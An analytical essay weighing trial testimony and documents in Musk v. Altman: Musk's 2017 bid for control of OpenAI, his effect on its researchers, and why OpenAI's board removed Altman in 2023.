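Musk asked for control at the start and for a quarter of the board after that. His terms would have allowed him to keep a majority, though he did not ask for a permanent one.

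The documents also partly support Altman's account of how much equity Musk wanted. On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. She worked for Musk and had no obvious reason to make him look greedy. None of the messages that OpenAI chose to publish mentions 90 percent, so that figure, which Altman called an early one, rests on his memory.

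Brockman and Sutskever also proposed, at one stage, that Musk own most of the company. Local News Matters, in its report on Brockman's first day of testimony, describes a plan from the two men that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of them 11 percent.

OpenAI has described Musk's demands more harshly over time. In its first public account, in March 2024, it said he wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". The December post replaced "initial board control" with "absolute control". Altman's phrase on the stand, total control "initially", was closer to the first account and fairer to Musk.

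### What the other participants said

Brockman supported Altman on nearly every point. He testified that Musk wanted "unilateral control" and a majority of the equity (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony*, 2026). He said that after he and Sutskever refused to give Musk that control at a meeting in August 2017, Musk stormed around the table so angrily that Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk instead picked up a painting Sutskever had made of a Tesla and left.

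Brockman had reasons to remember the talks this way. He was a defendant, with a stake in OpenAI that Molo said could be worth more than $30 billion. His journal from August 2017 also shows that he was thinking about money as well as AGI. KTVU reports an entry about "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", followed by a calculation that the outcome could make him a billion dollars. That gives some support to Musk's testimony that the others "really wanted" a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

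Musk's lawyers suggested that Brockman was not independent of Altman either. They produced an August 2017 email in which Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, told Musk that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million. Birchall expected the deal to give Brockman "greater allegiance toward Sam". Brockman denied concealing the deal but agreed that Musk had not known about it.

Sutskever is a better witness for Altman on this subject because he had little reason to protect him. Six years after the talks, he accused Altman of persistent lying, and he did not withdraw the accusation on the stand. He told jurors that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

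Zilis, who was closest to Musk, described the end of the talks as a "weird halfway breakup" in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted the nonprofit for the time being but stayed interested in a for-profit. She did not say that they had cheated Musk. Under cross-examination, she said she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

### The email of 20 September

The most useful document is an email called "Honest Thoughts", which Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they were willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but had not thought carefully enough about what his control would mean for the world.

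Their argument was close to the one Altman made in court. They said the proposed structure gave Musk "a path" to sole control of AGI. He had told them he did not want that, but they thought the talks showed how much absolute control mattered to him. They recalled that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he said he hated the job. They feared he would decide to keep control once the company was close to AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They did not want to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

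By referring to his current intent, the founders accepted that Musk was not planning to stay in control forever. They objected because nothing would stop him from changing his mind. This supports Altman's account of what worried them, but not the stronger claim that Musk demanded permanent control.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI in the long run, while Altman "stood his ground". They said the hope of a financial return within two or three years had influenced them. Their account, written in 2017, shows that Altman did not invent the objection for the trial.

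Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough". He said the others could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. He then added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

The email helps explain the mismatched dates in Altman's account of the money, because it shows Musk making further gifts conditional in September. Piedmont Exedra reported that Brockman thought Musk was using the gifts to force them to accept his terms. Musk's second message counts against that reading, since by then he was asking for a commitment to the nonprofit.

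Musk had some reason to feel badly treated. He had written a week earlier that he had "a really good feeling about this", and on 15 September Birchall had registered a public benefit corporation for him, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Musk told jurors that the others had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously". The email shows that they backed out late, but they had not yet made the final commitment. OpenAI says they "came close" to accepting.

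### "Enthusiastic about the non-profit structure"

Altman answered Musk's ultimatum with one line saying that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Molo showed the reply to Musk on redirect examination, and Musk testified that he had continued to fund OpenAI because of "these commitments".

The line helps Musk somewhat more in context than when quoted alone. Musk had just told the others to choose between leaving and staying with the nonprofit, and Altman was apparently choosing the nonprofit. A donor could easily take that as reassurance. But Altman expressed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure without promising never to add another one.

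Musk does not seem to have treated Altman's email as the commitment he wanted. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk would not accept that they were committed until he got two more board seats and they agreed to stay for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Zilis agreed on the stand that the two men never accepted the terms about staying and recruiting.

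Brockman's notes of 6 November are more awkward for Altman. They record him telling Brockman and Sutskever that if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". About seven weeks earlier, he had told Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The notes also show that he wanted Musk to stay involved and wanted to avoid a "war". Altman's views may have changed, or he may have liked the nonprofit without minding much what replaced it, but in either case Musk had reason to want to know that he was open to a b-corp.

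Brockman wrote at the time that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says he was explaining why they should not accept Musk's conditions, and that they never accepted them. That reading is plausible for the first remark but less plausible for the second, in which Brockman conceded that Musk would have a fair complaint.

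### The remark about Musk's children

In an exchange Altman called "particularly hair-raising", his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died. Bloomberg quotes Altman as saying Musk answered with "something like" he hadn't thought about it "a ton", but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman told jurors he did not feel comfortable with that.

Some coverage made this sound like a plan. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that, according to Altman, Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman's own account was more tentative. It included a "maybe" and an admission that Musk had barely considered the question, and Altman was paraphrasing a conversation from almost nine years earlier.

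It is unclear whether Altman heard the remark himself. He said that "my co-founders" had asked the question, which could mean that he was in the room or that they told him afterwards. He was probably there, since witnesses may normally testify only about things they perceived themselves, and news reports mention no objection from Musk's lawyers. However, lawyers do not always object to such testimony.

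Nobody else seems to have independently confirmed Altman's account of the remark. OpenAI had made the same claim in a January 2026 post, saying that Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI", so Altman did not first come up with it at trial. But Altman runs OpenAI, and the post, written four months before the trial ended, quoted no document to support the claim. The remark does not appear in the main news accounts of what Brockman, Sutskever and Zilis told the jury. Musk finished testifying on 30 April, almost two weeks before Altman took the stand, and does not appear to have responded to the claim since.

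Even if Altman quoted Musk accurately, the remark proves less than the headlines suggest. The other founders had asked Musk to assume that he still controlled OpenAI when he died, so his answer does not show that he expected to. Shares also pass to a person's heirs unless he arranges otherwise. The other founders were probably alarmed that Musk had not yet thought about a question they considered among the most important in the world.

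### The proposals to join Tesla

Altman testified that Musk repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb OpenAI, and that this would not have fitted OpenAI's mission. Brockman gave similar testimony, telling jurors that Tesla had a different purpose and that he doubted AGI research there could avoid being "sucked into AutoPilot", Tesla's driver-assistance system. He also said that Musk meant to keep the work secret because shareholders would not like it.

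By OpenAI's account, Musk began pressing to merge OpenAI with Tesla in the autumn of 2017, after the talks about a for-profit had failed. He offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, with exponential growth after that. The emails confirm the general idea, although some are less explicit than OpenAI's summary. On 31 January 2018, for example, Musk wrote that the only paths he could think of were "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both at once, which is not a proposal to merge them. Savitt had better evidence in an email where Musk called Tesla the only path to a "counterweight to Google". When Savitt asked whether he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, Musk said he was not sure what "attach" meant.

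These proposals are arguably better evidence that Musk wanted lasting control than the September 2017 terms, under which he expected his share of the votes to fall. Inside Tesla, OpenAI would have been a division of a company he ran, with no board of its own to outvote him. But by then he also thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to survive by itself. He may have wanted it inside Tesla mainly for Tesla's money, though this would also have given him control.

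Altman was apparently less opposed to working with Tesla in 2017 than his testimony might suggest. In the November notes, he said it depended on how "strategically dependent" OpenAI would be, and he could "imagine a way that works". The notes are too brief to show whether he meant a merger or something looser, such as having Tesla build the hardware.

### Altman's own wish to be chief executive

Altman also wanted to run the new company. Molo accused him of having been "fixated" on becoming its chief executive, according to The Mendocino Voice. The "Honest Thoughts" email supported that accusation. In it, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title was so important to him. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote, before asking the question about his "political goals" that Molo put to him in court.

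Altman answered that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. That explains the phrase, but not why his reasons for wanting the job at OpenAI had kept changing, which was the more serious complaint. His answer may also have left some jurors wondering whether he saw OpenAI as a step towards office, although nobody produced evidence that he did.

Molo argued that Altman had opposed Musk's control because he wanted to be chief executive himself. That may be partly true, but Musk was asking for more than that position. A chief executive normally answers to a board that can dismiss him. Musk also wanted to own most of the shares and appoint most of the board, so nobody could have dismissed him. This distinction looks weaker after 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned five days later. But the founders could not have known that in 2017, and it does not make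 Musk's terms any safer.

Molo used the email's doubts about Altman, while OpenAI's posts emphasise its warning about Musk. It is hard to accept one part and reject the other, because the same two people wrote both on the same afternoon, when they still hoped to work with both men. The fairest reading is that they distrusted Altman's motives but thought he was right about Musk's control.

### What would settle the rest

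Altman's testimony about the 90 percent figure, Musk's refusal to sign anything, and the remark about his children rests on memory. A draft contract with a date for giving up control, or an email rejecting one, would settle whether Musk refused. Early spreadsheets dividing up the shares might settle the 90 percent figure, if anyone kept them.

Brockman's notes are the obvious place to look for the remark about the children, since he wrote down other conversations from that autumn in detail. In January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts from them to give context for lines Musk's lawyers had quoted. None of the extracts mentions succession, although the same post made the claim about Musk's children. OpenAI would have had good reason to include such a note, so Brockman may never have written the exchange down. Without a record from the time, the best evidence would be sworn testimony from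 Brockman, Sutskever and Musk in answer to a direct question about it.

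## Did Musk's management harm OpenAI's researchers?

Altman told the jury that Musk had damaged OpenAI before leaving in 2018. He said Musk had required Brockman and Sutskever to rank the researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw through a bunch". *Sam Altman says Elon Musk's mind games were damaging OpenAI* (Roth, 2026) quotes him as saying that Musk did "huge damage" to the company's culture and that his departure "was a morale boost in some ways". Lopatto and Field report that Altman also said Musk had "demotivated some of our most key researchers".

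Musk could win his case even if he had managed badly, since a donor who treats staff badly can still insist that his gift be used properly. But his damages expert had credited him with at least half the value of the nonprofit's share, based partly on his nonfinancial contributions, and if Altman was right, some of those contributions did harm. The testimony also gave jurors another reason why the founders might have refused Musk control in 2017.

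### Why ranking might hurt research

Altman said researchers need long periods to pursue one idea and "psychological safety", roughly the confidence that they can try something and fail without being punished. Under Musk, he said, people felt they constantly had to show results and would lose their jobs if their short-term results weren't good enough. He acknowledged that Musk was known for managing this way, but said it "really didn't work" for the research that later made OpenAI successful.

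The reasoning is plausible. A researcher whose idea needs two years has little to show for most of that time, so a ranking by recent results will put her below a colleague who finishes several small projects. If the lowest-ranked researchers lose their jobs, the others learn to choose small projects.

Brockman testified that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told the researchers developing it that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Musk may have been right about how it performed that day, but the work led to OpenAI's most successful product, and a manager who judged it by its early output might have stopped it.

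The Dota 2 project is a counterexample because it produced results quickly. Brockman testified that the team doubled the number of processor cores every week and the software got twice as good. The software won its famous match in August 2017, while Musk was still on the board and demanding faster progress. Musk's approach therefore did not prevent OpenAI from doing important work, though Brockman said the project was his own idea.

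### The list and the layoffs

Brockman told jurors about the ranking a week before Altman did. He said Musk demanded a list of employees and what each had contributed, and that OpenAI then laid off five to ten people (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He described the effect on morale as "significantly negative" and said it made recruiting harder.

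OpenAI had about 50 people in 2017, so if the layoffs happened around then, between a tenth and a fifth of the staff lost their jobs. Lopatto and Lawler do not say when the layoffs happened or how many of those dismissed were researchers.

Molo replied that Brockman had carried out the layoffs himself. He also brought up a memo, written shortly before the board removed Brockman as a director in 2023, in which Sutskever criticised Brockman as a manager. The memo has little to do with the layoffs, but Molo's first point is fair. Brockman and Sutskever ran the lab day to day, and they could have refused or resigned. However, Molo's argument doesn't refute Brockman's main claim that Musk had insisted on the layoffs.

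Musk's power over OpenAI's researchers came from his money. Before OpenAI existed, Sutskever texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and that the work environment could become "very stressful". He wrote that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be paying for the lab. This is the best written support for Altman's account because Sutskever had no stake in a lawsuit when he wrote it. But he was only predicting how Musk would behave, and he joined OpenAI anyway.

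Sutskever could have settled much of this when he testified, because he supposedly helped to rank the researchers and by 2026 had no reason to favour Altman. But the coverage of his testimony seems to include nothing about the rankings, so Altman's account rests mainly on Brockman, his co-defendant, whose stake in OpenAI could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Bloomberg almost certainly erred in reporting that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, she makes that complaint about Altman.

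OpenAI's own witness Joshua Achiam also described the lab less gloomily. He joined as an intern in 2017 and became a full-time safety researcher that December. Lopatto and Field report that he compared OpenAI in those days to a graduate student lab, "collegiate" and "super intellectual", and said that seeing Musk in the office was "a bit like seeing Bigfoot through Plexiglass". He also said he appreciated that the lab had no "publish or perish" culture, which is hard to reconcile with a lab where everyone constantly had to show results.

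Both accounts could be true if Musk's demands came in bursts. Someone who arrived after the layoffs and rarely saw Musk might have found the lab pleasant while senior people still worried about his next visit. In that case, Altman's "constantly" would be too strong for the lab as a whole.

### The people Musk hired away

There is better evidence that Musk took staff away from OpenAI. In early 2017 he asked for help with Tesla's self-driving software, and Brockman, Sutskever and their colleagues Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on it. Brockman told jurors it was "pretty clear this was not something we could say no to".

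Musk then hired Karpathy. In a June 2017 email reproduced in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", but that it had to be done. In October he told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of his brain-implant company Neuralink, that Rapoport could recruit directly from OpenAI. The same month, through Zilis, he asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left the company.

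While Musk was co-chair of a charity that was struggling to compete with Google for researchers, he was helping his own companies to hire them. Altman's only recorded comment on this was that he was "annoyed", but it deserved more attention. Musk's emails prove what he did without relying on Altman's or Brockman's word, whereas nobody seems to have published the list of rankings.

### What Musk did for the lab

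Musk also brought in some of the researchers he is accused of demotivating. He played a key role in hiring Sutskever away from Google (Fortune, 2023), which ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman himself credited Musk with attracting talent. Musk had already founded xAI by then, and Altman had no need to flatter him.

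The two statements are compatible, because Musk's fame could attract researchers even if his methods later made them want to leave. Still, jurors who heard only about the chainsaw would have had a one-sided view of his effect on the staff.

Musk also helped with equipment. In April 2016 he persuaded Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to let OpenAI have one of the first units of a new supercomputer. On New Year's Day 2018, seven weeks before Musk left, Sutskever thanked him for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Brockman wrote to Musk the same day that it was "an honor to work alongside you".

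Lopatto noticed that the two men began every email to Musk with compliments, some of which read to her like grovelling, and they were also hoping he would start giving money again. But the remark about hardware is specific enough to take seriously, because Sutskever was thanking Musk for the same kind of pressure that Altman now complains about. According to Wang, Sutskever said in court that Musk had pushed him outside his comfort zone. That could be praise or complaint, but after the New Year note it sounds at least partly like praise.

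Musk had a reason for the pressure. He wrote to Neuralink colleagues in December 2016 that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI's sense of urgency was lower. If he believed that the winner of the race might control AGI, he would have worried that a comfortable lab would lose.

### The staff meeting of February 2018

OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving its board to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla (Huddleston, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*). This was true but incomplete, because Musk had also told the founders in January that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said something similar to the staff when he left.

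Achiam described that meeting to the jury on 13 May, the day after Altman testified. Nearly all the employees were there, about 50 or 60 people. Altman asked Musk a few questions and then let the staff ask theirs. As Piedmont Exedra reported Achiam's account, Musk said Tesla would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers as OpenAI. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

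Several safety researchers asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam also told him a race was unsafe because so much about AGI was still unknown. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told jurors. He said the remark was not friendly and that Musk was upset at being challenged.

Musk had testified two weeks earlier that he never called anyone a jackass, though he might have said something like "don't be a jackass". At the next staff meeting, colleagues including Dario Amodei gave Achiam a small trophy of the back half of a donkey, inscribed with a message to never stop being "a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers brought the trophy to court, but jurors only heard about it and did not see it.

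The trophy is good evidence that Musk used the word, because nobody would have made it otherwise. It fits Musk's version of the sentence as well as Achiam's, but it makes it less likely that the remark was friendly. It is also one of the few pieces of physical evidence of the staff's mood that winter. They apparently thought that standing up to Musk deserved a prize, and were relaxed enough to joke about it.

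Brockman remembered the meeting in much the same way. He said the speech might have been demoralising, and that Musk's answers about safety caused a strong negative reaction. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, he recalled Musk telling staff that safety served "no purpose" if the sheep insisted on it and the wolves did not. The Nightly summarises this as a plan to develop AI without regard for safety, but it reads more like an argument that careful labs achieve nothing if careless ones develop AI first. People who worry a lot about safety sometimes make that argument, though it would have done little to reassure the safety researchers in the room.

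Under cross-examination by Alexandra Eynon, one of Musk's lawyers, Achiam agreed that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million. Lopatto and Field report that he had also sold more than $10 million of shares. He was still OpenAI's "chief futurist" when he testified but had left by July, according to *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also reports that Musk's lawyer suggested the insult was meant to push Achiam out of his comfort zone, and that Achiam rejected this. His financial interest is a reason for caution about his praise of Altman and Brockman. There is less reason for caution about his account of the meeting, because dozens of people could have contradicted it.

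His story shows that Musk lost his temper with a junior researcher. It has no bearing on whether the rankings hurt anyone's work.

### After Musk left

Some of the coverage left out Altman's qualifier "in some ways", but he told jurors that the effect on morale was mixed. Some employees were relieved that they no longer had to "work this way". Others worried about money and about Musk's rival effort at Tesla, and wondered whether he would "take a vengeance" on them. The fear was reasonable, since Musk had just told them he would be competing for the same engineers.

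The staff's relief at Musk's departure may have been milder than it sounds. Musk wrote in January 2018 that he had had "trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months", so by February they were already working mostly without him. Perhaps they were glad that he would not be coming back.

On redirect Altman was harsher, saying that Musk had left the founders for dead. Lopatto and Field report that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had themselves discussed removing Musk from the board, which makes Altman's complaint of abandonment harder to accept. They also report that Brockman's journal contains the line "real decision is fire Elon". Brockman said he and Sutskever decided against removing him because it felt personally wrong.

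The phrase does not quite fit the finances either. Musk's $5 million quarterly gifts had stopped well before he resigned. In late August 2017, Birchall told him that he had "held off" on the latest one and asked whether to keep doing so, and Musk said yes. So the cut-off came during the control talks, as Altman said, although the last payment was in May. Musk kept paying the rent for another two and a half years.

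OpenAI raised nearly $50 million in 2018 from donors including Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, the video game executive Gabe Newell and Amazon Web Services. That was about two and a half times the $20 million a year that Musk had given in quarterly donations, so the charity could survive without him. Neither amount was enough to pay for the computing OpenAI wanted.

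### Evidence that nobody produced

The most useful documents would be the ranking list and the messages in which Musk asked for it. They would show when he asked, whether he named people or set a number to dismiss, and whether he repeated the demand. The people who lost their jobs could say what reasons OpenAI gave them. It would also help to hear from researchers who stayed but have no shares in OpenAI and no quarrel with either man.

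The best evidence on morale would be staff surveys from 2017 and 2018, or records of who resigned or turned down job offers, and why. A fall in resignations after February 2018 would support Altman, but it could have another cause. Within about a year, OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary and could offer researchers equity, which would have improved morale under almost any manager.

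## Why did OpenAI's board remove Altman in 2023?

The directors who removed Altman said they could no longer rely on what he told them. Three of them said much the same under oath for Musk's lawsuit, and so did Murati, who was chief technology officer when he was removed. Altman agreed that trust had broken down but denied trying to deceive anyone. The dispute is mostly over whether he had earned the distrust, and the witnesses varied a good deal in how much they had seen firsthand.

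### The five days

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman.

The board announced the decision the next day. It said that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned within hours.

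Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about coming back and to Anthropic about a merger. On Sunday they publicly stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By Monday Microsoft had announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

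### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever set out his case against Altman in a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Lopatto and Lawler report that Sutskever told the jury this behaviour reduced trust and productivity at OpenAI and made it harder to build AGI safely.

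In his October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He compiled the memo only after he had taken his concerns to the independent directors and one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) is therefore probably overstating the time he spent collecting evidence when it reports about a year.

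He said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever thought that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he based this on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and never asked Lightcap about it. The claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman also came from Murati, and Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of nobody who had interviewed them.

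At least one of Sutskever's complaints came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asked whether he perceived that as lying, his own lawyer objected and he never answered. Managers often tell two rivals different things to avoid a quarrel, but if both cannot be true, at least one rival has been misled. Another complaint was weaker because it described indecision, not dishonesty. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

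Sutskever conceded that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But when Eddy asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view of one of the episodes, he said no. He seems to regret his limited checking more than his conclusions.

Sutskever had good financial reasons to be gentle with OpenAI. According to Wang, Sutskever estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, and he testified at his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it went against those interests, although he had left OpenAI in 2024 to found another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

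### Murati and the safety review

Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, so her own testimony matters more than his. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No."

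Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati had gone to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as its general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. She then put the model through the review as a precaution. Sutskever and McCauley identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo in their depositions.

Murati knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she could not know directly what Kwon had told Altman.

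Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that Murati also said "not always" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other.

She also complained that Altman created chaos, and Bloomberg was wrong to report that she meant Musk. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a Business Insider report that gives her words as "it is about Sam creating chaos". She had made a similar point in September 2022, in a list of complaints that she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from others.

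The 2022 document is valuable because she wrote it more than a year before the firing and before anyone sued. However, it describes a difficult boss more than a dishonest one. At trial, she also called her criticism "completely management related" and said it was not about safety. That is a strange way to describe a complaint that Altman had wrongly told her a model could skip a safety review. She probably meant that she objected to what Altman had told her and did not think the model was dangerous.

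Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she might gain from damage to OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which a witness trying to ruin him would be unlikely to say.

### What Toner and McCauley knew

Toner said the board fired Altman for a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. She said the pattern related to his honesty and candour, his resistance to the board's oversight, his manipulation of its processes, and complaints from two of his executives.

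Toner's best-known example was the release of ChatGPT. Lopatto and Lawler report that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, while Business Insider reports that she found out when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, Altman did not tell her. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the "entire board" was extremely concerned about the lack of communication. Directors know whether they were told something, so this is among the best-established complaints against Altman. But the complaint is only that he didn't inform the board, and Toner said she had not been surprised because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

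Two other episodes come from Toner's deposition, which Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes at length. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a person was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Altman promised Toner that he would talk to D'Angelo about this, but she later found out that he had either not done so or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching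 for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active.

Toner knew firsthand what the board had agreed and what Altman had promised. She did not hear Altman's conversation with D'Angelo, if there was one, so D'Angelo would be the better witness on that.

Altman also told the directors that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician whom he expected to rejoin the board. They objected and he dropped the idea. Toner saw the proposal as "total disregard for the board's independence". Her concern was reasonable, because a director who owes his chief executive a large favour cannot easily supervise him. But Altman raised the idea with the board first, which is slight evidence of candour.

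McCauley's deposition contains the nearest thing to a full list of reasons. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety board review.
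- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He said that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Altman allegedly made false statements about the GPT-4 enhancements, Toner and the legal advice, but the allegation about the India test and ChatGPT is only that he failed to mention them. Microsoft ran the India release, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of The New Yorker's investigation, so the complaint against Altman was that he kept quiet about it.

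The remark about Toner may be the most damaging item. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman disliked the article, and so did Sutskever, who called its publication by a serving director "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave. But as Lopatto and Lawler describe the testimony, Altman told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign, and McCauley denied saying so. The allegation doesn't depend on a long chain of hearsay, because Sutskever heard Altman's claim directly and McCauley knew what she had said. Altman might have mistaken a milder comment from her for agreement, but that mistake would have been convenient for someone who wanted Toner gone.

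McCauley's description of the company as a whole was less well supported. She said that people were copying Altman's behaviour and that there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". But she was an outside director, and Sutskever recalled seeing her at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings. At that rate, she would not have seen much of how employees treated one another. When Molo put her accusation to Altman, he used the word "toxic", which does not appear in that quotation, so Altman may have been literally correct that he had not heard the accusation "in those words".

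The four witnesses' accounts are not fully independent. Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and McCauley knew about GPT-4 Turbo from screenshots. The GPT-4 Turbo story appears in three people's evidence but seems to originate with Murati alone. However, the directors did not need Murati to tell them about ChatGPT, the attempt to remove D'Angelo, or Altman's undisclosed ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. Without her evidence there would still be a case against Altman, mostly that he kept his directors poorly informed and tried to choose who sat on the board.

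### Altman's account

Altman testified that the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain. He warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it". They said it was too late to stop. He described the hours that followed as a "fog of war" and went to Brockman's house to work out how to stabilise the company.

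Altman called the episode an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes his answer to the accusation: "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

Molo kept returning to the board's statement. Daily Journal reports that Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning". He was right that there were other reasons. Toner listed several, including resisting oversight and manipulating the board, but these are hardly better than lacking candour.

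A text message supports Altman's recollection of the invitation. Early on Monday 20 November, he asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", so he evidently believed at the time that they had. Murati did not confirm it and replied that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night. That weekend the board was also discussing a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, so it was probably divided or changing its mind.

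The directors might have thought Altman dishonest and still wanted him back because the company was collapsing without him. So even a firm invitation to return would not show that they had invented their reasons for removing him.

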